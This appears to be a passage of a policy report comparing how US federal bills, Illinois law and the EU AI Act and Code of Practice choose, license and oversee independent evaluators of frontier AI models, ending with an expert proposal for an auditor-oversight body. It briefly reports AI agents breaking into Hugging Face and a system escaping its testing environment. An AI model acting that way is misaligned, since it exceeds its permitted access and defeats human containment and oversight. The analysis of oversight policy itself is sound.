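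The access right covers models that the developer uses only inside the company, so it should apply to some of the riskiest systems before the public hears of them. But an IVO might have to argue that it also covers a model still in training.

The IVO would decide how often to report, but would have to do so at least once every six months. Each report would go to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first. The developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO what it planned to fix, and the IVO would have seven more days to give a signed opinion on whether that was enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would send the government its response, including the IVO's opinion, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

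If new information overturned an earlier finding, the IVO would have to file a supplemental report within seven days. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance to check whether another reviewer could reproduce the first IVO's findings. Few other proposals let anyone check an evaluator's work after the fact.

An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The IVO itself could not halt a model, but the Secretary could suspend or restrict its development, release or internal use, first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of up to 90 days. Breaking such an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

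The public version could leave out trade secrets, security information, the developer's methods of preventing risk and a few other categories, as long as it described and justified each cut. If a federal or participating state attorney general thought a cut too broad, the Under Secretary would have 30 days to review it and could read the full text. Most of what Anthropic cut from METR's report in November would probably still count as a trade secret, but a government official would have read it. Journalists and outside researchers could not get the cut material through freedom-of-information requests, because the bill exempts the reports.

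### Penalties and immunity

A developer that refused to retain an IVO, blocked its access or failed to publish its report would face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. The US Attorney General could sue for the penalty, as could any state attorney general who had opted in to receive the reports. The penalty would be minor for a company with billions in revenue, but the same officials could also seek a court order, which a company could not treat as a business expense.

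The penalties in this part of the bill apply only to developers. The bill prohibits an IVO from knowingly making a material misrepresentation, but the main sanction for doing so is loss of its licence. The general federal law against false statements to the government would presumably also apply.

The bill also limits lawsuits against IVOs. If a model that a licensed IVO had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the IVO only for death or serious physical injury that resulted from wilful misconduct, not for property damage. They would have to prove their case by clear and convincing evidence. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from a law that shields makers of emergency vaccines and treatments. An IVO that had followed the rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct.

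There is a good argument for some protection. A catastrophe could cause billions of dollars in losses, no insurer is likely to cover a small non-profit for that, and few good evaluators would apply without insurance. But the shield protects careless evaluators as fully as careful ones, which goes well beyond what this argument supports. A cap on damages would have kept some pressure on evaluators to do good work. The clause also refers only to licensed IVOs, so a subcontractor might lack the protection despite being the least able to pay.

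The FRONTIER Act requires developers to hire an evaluator and gives the evaluator legal protection. Unlike California's 2025 bill, it gives developers no special defence in court.

### Whether enough verifiers would exist

A developer's duty to retain an IVO would begin one year after the Under Secretary first licensed one "with capacity to accept an engagement", or 90 days after the developer entered the top tier, whichever was later. Developers would therefore not have to retain an IVO before one was available, but the duty would never begin if no applicant qualified or if an unsympathetic Under Secretary approved none. The bill requires the Under Secretary to write the rules within 180 days but sets no deadline for a first licence.

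Congress would depend on the Government Accountability Office (GAO), its own investigative agency, to notice such a failure. The GAO would report every year on how many IVOs held licences, whether they could meet demand, what kept others out of the market, and how independent they were from the AI industry. It could recommend changes but not make them. Its first report would be due a year after the bill became law, perhaps only six months after the licensing rules, so there might be very few licensed IVOs to report on.

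The time limit for every very large developer would start running once one IVO was licensed, even if that IVO could serve only one of them. Developers might then compete for its time, which would give it more leverage over access but also press it to take on too much work. The GAO report is the only part of the bill that addresses this directly.

### From the June draft to the July bill

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in early June 2026. According to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft already included IVOs and also covered workforce development, AI literacy, cybersecurity and international standards. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would have barred certain state AI laws for three years, and quoted a safety group that thought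 the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Opposition gathered quickly. Within a week, Trahan told reporters that she was open to changes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026). On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze. They warned that the technology industry would use it to challenge state measures in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

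The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the draft. They kept only the parts that concerned the Commerce Department, narrowed the override of state law and tightened the provisions on auditing and reporting, according to *What They're Saying*, published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office. It also helped that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that month. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored the bill, cited an AI system's escape from its testing environment in her statement on the day the bill was introduced.

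The July bill drops both the broad freeze and the three-year limit. It overrides fewer kinds of state law, but permanently, so a state that disliked the federal rules on auditing could no longer wait for the override to expire.

### What would happen to state schemes

Section 9 of the bill forbids states to adopt or enforce any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, third-party auditing and verification of how developers manage those risks, and incident reporting. Lawyers call this pre-emption. States could still apply general laws, regulate companies that use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases.

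It is not obvious how "new" applies to a law already in force. The sponsors' intention is clearer, because the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) named California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the clause was aimed at. A court would probably read the ban on enforcement as covering them, but developers and states would have to litigate the point.

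California's two auditor laws would probably survive because neither imposes duties on developers. SB 813 only lets an evaluator seek official recognition, and AB 1405 regulates auditors. AB 1405's register would be used less, though, because it covers audits of compliance with state law, and if SB 53 fell, nobody would need to audit a developer's safety framework under Californian law. The register would still matter for audits under other state laws, such as those on discrimination. California could also end up with IVOs that had no federal licence, which would confuse buyers because both kinds would have the same name.

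A bigger problem is that the override would apply as soon as the bill became law, while the federal duties would take effect later. If the president signed the bill on 1 July 2027, the licensing rules would be due at the end of that year and the first safety frameworks and compliance audits by July 2028. If the Under Secretary also licensed the first IVO in July 2028, very large developers would have until July 2029 to retain one, and the first IVO report might come around the end of 2029. By then, states would have been unable to require independent reviews for about two and a half years.

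AVERI, a non-profit that promotes the auditing of frontier AI, asked the sponsors to leave state laws in place until their federal replacements were ready. That would fix most of the problem and add little burden for developers, who already comply with the state laws.

Trahan has since proposed a more thorough change. On 19 November she released a new summary under which the federal law would be a floor, overriding weaker state laws but leaving more protective ones in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). She had not released the full text by the end of that month. Broadband Breakfast asked who would decide whether a state law was more protective, and the answer is far from clear for auditor schemes. A state might require every developer to be audited by a registered auditor who need not pass an exam, while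 the federal law required a licensed expert for only the biggest developers. Each law would be stricter in one respect. If states had to prove clause by clause that their laws were more protective, the floor could produce as many lawsuits as the original override.

### Supporters and critics

Many of the bill's supporters wanted changes. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it by far the best AI safety bill introduced anywhere, but saw flaws to fix. AVERI called it the strongest federal proposal to date and asked for clearer auditing provisions. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, thought it much better than the June draft but said important issues remained. Trahan's office collected these comments to promote the bill, so they leave out its outright opponents.

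Andrew Freedman, chief executive of Fathom, which sponsored California's SB 813, praised the idea of a "competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes". The federal bill holds verifiers accountable through their licences but removes most of their accountability in court. Fathom hoped to be licensed under the California bill, so it may have a direct interest in such a market.

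Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, argued on more practical grounds that federal third-party evaluation could quickly build capacity beyond the executive branch's improvised responses and show what developers were doing with models inside their companies. Continuous access is probably the bill's greatest advantage over one-off testing before release.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that favours AI regulation, was less enthusiastic. Many safety groups shared the view expressed in the title of ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). Even Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and co-sponsor, called the bill imperfect. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August he was seeking new language on containing models during tests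 and a September committee session to amend the bill.

Opponents of pre-emption came from both parties. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah whose own AI bill died after the White House opposed it, told a Washington panel on 1 December that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The three-year clause was in the June draft, not in the FRONTIER Act, but a permanent override would trouble him at least as much. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who will join the House leadership in January, would reject any bill that stopped states from going beyond federal standards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). He is drafting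 his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

Industry wants the override. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told the December panel that companies needed one harmonised approach across the country. He also said that legislators should first define what an AI audit would measure and against what standard, and suggested drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). His concern is a fair one for the FRONTIER Act, whose standard depends on weighing benefits against catastrophes that have not happened. However, ISO standards mostly cover how a company manages AI, so they would help the compliance auditor far more than the IVO.

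Some members of Congress doubt that private evaluators can replace government reviews. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, said in November that they can help developers but lack the necessary capacity and security clearances, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The FRONTIER Act does not require clearances, and an IVO without them could not see classified intelligence about how attackers use AI. The two approaches are compatible, though, because a government agency could test a model before release and an IVO could monitor the company all year.

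### Where the bill stood in December 2026

The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science, Space, and Technology Committee on the day it was introduced. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no later action. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Any bill that Congress has not passed will lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce it.

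*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan might advance the new version without Obernolte, who had not signed on to her changes. Besides the floor for state laws, the new version would widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. These duties would legally require something like the review that METR carried out at Anthropic by agreement.

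The November elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but in the Senate they would need four Republicans to overcome a filibuster and 11 to override a veto. A veto is plausible because the administration's March legislative framework sought a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), whereas a federal floor would leave the stricter state laws in place. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), saw bipartisan interest in frontier safety but thought divided government made the scope and timing of any law uncertain. At the December panel, neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive law within a year.

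Rival federal bills would give the work to government. The American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced on 10 November, would have the National Security Agency review powerful models for 30 days before release, extendable by another 30. Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. As reported, neither bill would license or accredit outside evaluators. In the Senate, the VET AI Act would still produce only recommendations on who is qualified.

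## Illinois and the European Union: outside reviewers required, no accreditor named

Illinois and the EU both provide for outside reviewers in their frontier AI rules, but neither first settled who is qualified to do the reviews. An Illinois law will require the largest developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028. An EU code of practice commits the developers that sign it to bring in outside evaluators before they release their most capable models. Neither has set up a body to approve these reviewers, so developers choose their own and officials can object afterwards.

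### Who needs an auditor in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a client note from the law firm Skadden, counts Illinois as the third state to regulate large developers' safety practices, after California and New York, and the first to require independent audits. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the bill, according to California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

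The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an audit of any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, it has no spending test, so a company that trained a leading model cheaply would still need an auditor if its revenue were high enough. A start-up funded by investors would not need one while its revenue stayed below the threshold, however capable its model.

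Each covered developer must publish and follow a safety framework covering ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its protection of unreleased models and the risks of models it uses only internally. The audit checks compliance with the section of the Act that contains these duties. The auditor need not check compliance with the rules on reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers, which are in other sections.

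The framework must also describe the developer's approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risk. Because this requires only a description, a developer could apparently comply by explaining that it uses very few. Illinois therefore requires an outside auditor but lets the developer decide how much outside testing its models get.

The duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. Congress could override it before then. The Act also lets a developer follow a federal law instead, if the state's emergency management agency finds that law's audits at least as strict.

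### What the Illinois auditor sees and reports

The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may forbid copying, restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read the materials on site. The Act does not mention access to staff or models, both of which the FRONTIER Act would give a licensed verifier. An auditor that wanted to interview staff would have to argue that it couldn't assess the company's controls otherwise, and would probably succeed.

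The auditor's report must contain:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied";
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommended improvements;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to carry out the framework;
- the people who worked on the audit, and any conflicts of interest they have;
- the method and the kind of information the auditor reviewed;
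- the lead auditor's signature.

Specialists could use the list of names to check whether anyone on the team had ever worked on frontier safety. However, unlike California's AB 1405, the Act does not require the auditor to report gaps in its access, so a reader would have to infer them from the description of what the auditor reviewed.

The report goes to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the state's Attorney General and emergency management agency. The developer may redact trade secrets and anything whose disclosure would harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it describes and justifies the redactions. Officials may ask for access to the report, but the Act lets the developer make the same redactions then too, so the state would be judging the audit from a copy edited by the audited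 company.

Another clause exempts unredacted reports held by officials from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some. The Attorney General could presumably demand one in a lawsuit. The developer must keep the full text for as long as a frontier model is in use and for five years afterward.

### What the auditing standards could be

The Illinois Act requires auditors to work "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but does not define the phrase. In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" are the rules that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants writes for audits of private companies' accounts. They require an auditor to stay independent, plan the work, gather enough evidence and treat it sceptically. The Act does not say whether it means these rules, which concern financial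 statements.

A court could use the general principles and take the rest from the accountants' assurance standard, ISAE 3000, or the inspection standard, ISO/IEC 17020, though neither covers what makes a good test of a model.

Even a compliance audit can require expert judgement, for instance when a framework promises state-of-the-art tests. The Act partly accounts for this by requiring the same "demonstrated competence" as the FRONTIER Act, including experience with employing or contracting technical experts. Read literally, this requires an auditor to have hired experts before but not to use any on the audit in question, so a large accounting firm that had once hired a safety researcher might qualify.

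Vague frameworks are a separate obstacle. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes a kind of commitment that several developers publish, "we may also solicit external expert input", and points out that nobody can meaningfully audit it. Illinois also penalizes developers that break their own frameworks, so precise promises carry more legal risk than vague ones. Better auditors would not change the incentive to be vague. The centre wants other states to set substantive standards for the frameworks.

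Nobody is responsible for deciding whether an auditor's work was adequate. The Attorney General could sue the developer for failing to obtain the audit that the Act requires, and a court would have to decide, probably after hearing rival expert witnesses, what competent auditors of frontier models normally do. Only a few audits will exist by then, so the first auditors will greatly influence the standard. If their work is lenient, it will be hard to show that later lenient work departs from accepted practice.

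NYU Stern suggests that the emergency management agency issue non-binding guidance on what counts as an adequate audit. This seems the cheapest available improvement. The agency would need staff who understand the subject, but the Act lets it charge large developers to cover the cost of running the scheme. The agency must also report every year from January 2029, so its first report could draw on a year of audits, and it may recommend changes to the law.

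### Outside evaluators under the EU Code

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Illinois figure. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists the duties as running evaluations and adversarial tests, reducing risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model from cyberattack, with no requirement to hire an outside reviewer.

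That requirement comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission, the EU's executive, published on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary. A developer can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code, while one that does not sign must show this another way. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral.

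Under the Code's chapter on safety and security, signatories will ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test the model, in addition to the developer's own tests. (The chapter is reproduced in *Safety & Security Chapter* by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI.) This applies to the full risk assessment that a developer must complete before it puts a model on the market, and to reassessments after a significant change. Lighter checks during development don't require an outside evaluator, so a model that a company uses only internally may never be tested by one.

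An evaluator is adequately qualified if it:

- has significant expertise in the risk concerned, and skill and experience in evaluating models;
- has appropriate information security;
- has agreed to protect commercial secrets, if it needs to see them.

The Code also gives some indications of what expertise means for testers. They might have a PhD or recognised publications relevant to the risk, have designed a published and widely used evaluation method, or have worked for three years in a directly relevant field. Equivalent experience also counts. These criteria are sensible and quite easy to check, but a team could meet all of them and still be bad at getting a model to perform at its best.

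"Independent external" means having no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and reaching conclusions free from its control. The Code does not say when fees become financial dependence. A firm that earns 5% of its income from OpenAI is presumably independent and one that earns 80% presumably is not, but most small evaluators are somewhere between. Illinois's narrower test forbids the auditor and the developer to have a financial interest in each other. That clearly rules out shareholdings, but it may not rule out a second contract for consulting, like the one Arthur Andersen had with Enron.

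The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, has been trying to define the qualifications more precisely. In its call for participants in an expert workshop, the office described appropriate requirements for independence and qualification as critical to the credibility of external evaluation, and said it was developing them with the expert community. The Commission reported on the workshop in *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Under the Code, though, the developer still decides whether an evaluator qualifies.

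### When a developer need not use one

The first of the Code's two exceptions is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score at most negligibly higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, and the developer must see no new way for it to cause harm. A cheaper version of an existing model will often qualify, but a developer's new flagship almost never should.

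The reference model can be one that went on sale before the Code appeared, or one that has since passed the developer's full risk assessment. The Code does not require outside testing of the reference model, so a developer could use a model that no external evaluator has tested as the reference for a whole family of models.

The second exception applies if the developer looks for a qualified evaluator and fails to appoint one. It must search early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notify the evaluators it identifies. If it cannot appoint one, it may proceed, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. The Code does not require it to delay the release or ask the AI Office for names.

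The exception is reasonable in a field with so few evaluators. Without it, a few small organisations could hold up any release because they were busy. But the exception also rewards a half-hearted search. A developer could set security conditions that no ten-person research group could meet, advertise for four weeks and report that nobody suitable had applied. The Code suggests allowing at least another 20 business days for most evaluations, so search and testing together take about eight weeks. A developer in a hurry therefore has a reason to want the search to fail.

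The AI Office can check this through the report that the developer sends it when releasing the model. If the developer used an outside evaluator, it must explain the choice using the qualification criteria and attach any available evaluator report, as far as confidentiality terms allow. If it used none, it must justify that decision. The AI Office receives the developer's report with only the redactions that national security law requires, while the public gets at most a summary.

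Unless the similarly-safe exception applies, signatories commit to giving an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model after release, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Each signatory in effect accredits evaluators for its own models, but it must publish its criteria for choosing among applicants, so an evaluator that is turned down can compare its record with them.

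### How signatories have applied the rules

The explanations go to the AI Office, so the public can see very little of this. Two signatories brought in outside reviewers in the second half of 2026, but Anthropic said the reason for METR's review was the pace of its own progress, and OpenAI's four assessors followed a promise that Sam Altman made in September. Neither case is good evidence that the Code changed whom a developer chose. The public also has no count of how often signatories have relied on the second exception, which would be the most useful single number for judging whether the rule works.

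Signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently, according to a Commission page that the website AI for Less Suffering quotes. The taskforce could agree on what counts as financial dependence or a serious search without any change to the Code.

### The Commission's own experts

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office may evaluate a model itself, rather than rely on the developer's choice of evaluator, to investigate a systemic risk or to judge compliance when the information it has gathered is not enough. It must first consult the board that represents the member states. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work and can request access to the model through a software interface or other technical means, including source code.

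The experts must meet the conditions that *Article 68* of the Act sets for a standing scientific panel: particular expertise in AI, independence from any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and the ability to work diligently, accurately and objectively. The Commission may choose them from the panel or elsewhere. The panel has 60 members, and Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, is its lead scientific adviser, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

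Article 92's independence condition is much stricter than the Code's. An evaluator that works for Google can be independent of Mistral under the Code, but Article 92 requires independence from every provider. Commercial firms that depend on developers' fees would probably fail this condition, and people at universities would pass most easily. The panel's rules also provide for the European Commission to pay members for work that the AI Office requests, so the developer doesn't fund it. The stricter condition leaves a smaller pool of evaluators, since many of the people with recent experience of testing frontier models work for developers or for firms that sell to them.

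The regulation governing these evaluations came into force on 10 August 2026. It sets out how the Commission selects and appoints experts and the technical means by which developers must give access, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. An earlier draft would have let the Commission require access to model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and hosting infrastructure as well as source code, according to the law firm CMS. In April, the Future of Life Institute (2026) supported the draft's broad access powers and proposed seven improvements.

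Under Article 92, the Commission picks people for one task, more like a court appointing an expert witness than a regulator issuing licenses. The article creates no list of approved evaluators, and being picked gives someone no official standing with developers.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can request documents, run evaluations, demand corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Stan (2026) reported a few days earlier, in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, that the evaluation unit had 36 staff. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had called for 100 in the AI Office's safety unit.

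The office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. According to Mondaq, the office sent two sets. In one, it asked developers about safety, security, monitoring after release and, explicitly, independent external evaluations. The other went to more than 30 companies and concerned training data and copyright.

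The Commission has not named the recipients. In October Arab48 reported that the replies from more than 30 companies were about safety and security, so it is uncertain how many developers had to answer questions about their evaluators. A request does not imply a breach. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission could next conduct an evaluation under Article 92, but there was no public sign of one by early December.

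External evaluation was still among the first things the office asked about. A developer that had picked a weak evaluator, or none, would have had to defend that choice in writing within weeks of the powers taking effect.

### Who pays for a bad choice

| | Illinois auditor | Evaluator under the EU Code | Article 92 expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | Developer | Developer | Commission |
| Task | Audit compliance every year | Test the model before release | Evaluate a model when the AI Office decides to |
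| Independence | No financial interest in the developer, or the reverse | No dependence on that developer | Independent of every AI provider |
| Official access to the findings | Redacted report | Evaluator's report, within confidentiality terms | Direct |

Illinois and the EU both put the legal risk of choosing a bad reviewer on the developer, since neither penalizes the reviewer. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for failing to obtain a proper audit, and up to $3 million for each later violation. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Only the Attorney General can sue, and would have to prove that the auditor lacked competence, which nobody has defined. Most of the risk of a bad audit in Illinois therefore falls on the people a sound audit might have protected.

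In the EU the maximum fine for these developers is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. To impose a fine, the Commission would have to show a breach of the Act. Hiring a poor evaluator is not in itself a breach, but it would weaken the developer's claim to have tested the model properly. The Commission can also have its own experts test the model and compare results. A developer therefore has a stronger reason to choose an evaluator carefully in the EU than in Illinois, provided the AI Office has enough staff to read the explanations it receives.

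A reviewer that does careless work faces neither risk. It may lose clients, or it may gain some.

### What an accreditor would add

An accreditor would check reviewers before they started work and could withdraw their accreditation. In Illinois, this would give "demonstrated competence" a meaning that developers could rely on and the Attorney General could enforce. Developers might welcome accreditation because hiring an accredited auditor would give them a good defense if they were accused of picking an incompetent one. Accreditation would not stop a developer from redacting the report or writing a framework too vague to audit.

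In the EU, accreditation would most clearly help by making the second exception harder to use, which covers developers that search for an evaluator and find none. With a public list of accredited evaluators, a developer could hardly claim this exception without explaining why each one was unsuitable. But if the criteria were so strict that only three organisations qualified, and all three were busy, developers would have an official excuse to release models without any outside test.

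Some outside review has worked without an accreditor. METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic while relying on the company for access. The Code's post-release protections for evaluators also apply whether or not they are accredited. A signatory may not retaliate against evaluators for testing or publishing as long as they follow its basic rules, and normally may not delay their findings by more than 30 business days. Illinois's approach cannot be judged yet because its first audits are more than a year away.

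How much the EU needs an accreditor depends largely on the number of developers. The Code's drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 would fall under the safety chapter. An office with a few dozen staff can read 15 explanations of why a company chose its evaluator and question the weak ones. The drafters also warned that the 10^25 threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years unless the Commission changed it. The office could then no longer review each choice individually, and a list of already vetted evaluators would save it a great deal of work.

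## The expert proposal for a body that inspects auditors

The most detailed plan for an accreditor of frontier evaluators came from outside government. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed that private auditors examine the leading AI developers and that an independent body inspect the auditors. Their main model was the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. The plan's merit therefore depends on the board's record and on whether AI auditing has the conditions that let the board work.

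### Who is behind the plan

*Frontier AI Auditing* has 48 authors, not all of whom endorse every claim. They include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, researchers from Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford, and staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which test frontier models. Others work for UL Solutions, a product-testing company, and the AI Underwriting Company, a specialist insurer. These organisations know the field well, but they have a stake in its growth because an overseer would inspect some of them and bring business to others.

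The lead author, Miles Brundage, left OpenAI in October 2024 after seven years there, then co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a think tank. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* described its aim as making outside auditing of frontier AI "effective and universal". Kahn's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reported that AVERI did not intend to conduct audits itself, so it does not share Fathom's conflict of interest over California's SB 813. AVERI had raised $7.5 million of a planned $13 million. Its donors included Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that Brundage said valued audits as a way to check compliance with the standards it writes.

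### What counts as an audit

Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as outsiders verifying a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditors must have deep, secure access to non-public information. By this definition, an academic who finds a serious flaw in a public chatbot without such access has done useful work but not an audit.

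The audit covers the whole company because a correct finding about one model can still be misleading. An auditor might find a public chatbot well controlled while the developer's staff use a more capable model with wider permissions. The developer might relax a filter a week after the test. Thieves might copy the model's weights and run it without filters. For the same reason, Brundage and his co-authors want an audit's conclusions to lapse when the facts they are based on change.

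They propose four levels of assurance, which tell readers how far to trust a conclusion. The costs are their own loose estimates.

| Level | Time | Access | What the auditor could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | Typically a few weeks | Several versions of a model through a software interface, and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
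| 2 (moderate) | Months | Part of the model's inner workings, extensive documents, samples of logs, staff interviews | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 (high) | Continuous, over several years | Every model in full, and authority to examine anything of concern | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 (very high) | Continuous | Training data, hardware and sites, with inspections at short notice | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

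The paper recommends level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Level 4 is meant for cases such as an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would assume the other might cheat. Nobody can yet audit at level 3 or 4, though Brundage and his co-authors thought both might be possible during 2027 if investment began soon.

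METR's work at Anthropic in autumn 2026 lasted eleven weeks and included staff interviews, so it resembled a level 2 audit in length and partly in access. But it mostly concerned the pace of Anthropic's progress, while a level 2 audit would also look at security and how the company decides to release a model.

The levels would make reports easier to read, since someone who saw "level 1" would know that the auditor had largely taken the company's word. However, the levels describe effort and access, which indicate little about the quality of the tests. A team could spend a year inside a developer and still use a poor test of whether a model helps people make a pathogen.

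### Private auditors and a public overseer

Brundage and his co-authors prefer private auditors because most governments struggle to recruit and keep specialists, and to adapt as fast as the technology changes. They also don't want one institution to have all the power over AI. But they think private auditors without public supervision would gradually come to treat audits as a formality.

The proposal uses the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning. Two of these planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The American aviation regulator had let Boeing certify 96% of the aircraft's parts itself, and lacked the expertise to see that a flight-control system was dangerous. This is a good argument against letting developers check themselves, but a weaker one for private auditors, because the body overseeing them would need the same scarce experts. The proposal would make that body a non-profit,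 which can pay more than a government can.

The overseer would set standards for auditors, accredit them, inspect their work and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. It could fine auditors or refer serious cases for enforcement. Governments would approve its standards, and several of them could appoint and remove its board members, so that no single government controlled it. Many board members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries. To check an audit, the overseer might have a second auditor repeat it with the same access. This would be a strong test, but it would be expensive and would reveal a developer's secrets to another team.

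The paper also recommends a programme to accredit individuals and organisations. Individuals would first qualify in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and could add specialisms such as biosecurity. Organisations would qualify through their credentialed staff and quality management. Specialists without accreditation could still do limited technical work on an audit, so a team could bring in a virologist for two weeks. The programme would also train academics, since many people at universities have the right technical skills.

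It is unclear who would run the programme. The paper gives the job to "the AI evaluation ecosystem", in practice mainly the evaluators, but also lists accreditation among the overseer's powers. A law creating the overseer could take years, and if evaluators ran accreditation in the meantime, they would set the entry requirements for their own profession.

### Legal protection and money

Auditors of frontier models face legal risks out of proportion to their fees. A developer might sue over an unfavourable report, and victims of a disaster might sue an auditor who missed the cause. Independent researchers risk losing their accounts, or worse, because developers' terms of service can forbid the tests they want to run.

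Brundage and his co-authors recommend a "safe harbour" that would protect testers from lawsuits and account suspensions if they work in good faith, disclose weaknesses responsibly and do not misuse what they learn. A developer could promise much of this protection in a contract without waiting for a law. Auditors who ignored established best practice would lose it, which makes the proposal better than the FRONTIER Act's shield, which also covers careless verifiers. Brundage and his co-authors also warn against giving developers a broad shield in return for shallow audits.

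The experts are less definite about who should pay auditors. They want to move away from developers paying auditors directly and list alternatives: insurers, a pool run by a regulator, large customers, or a levy on the industry. They recommend none of these because there is little evidence on how such arrangements work. They asked for progress by the end of 2026, but none of the American laws and bills on private auditors has adopted an alternative.

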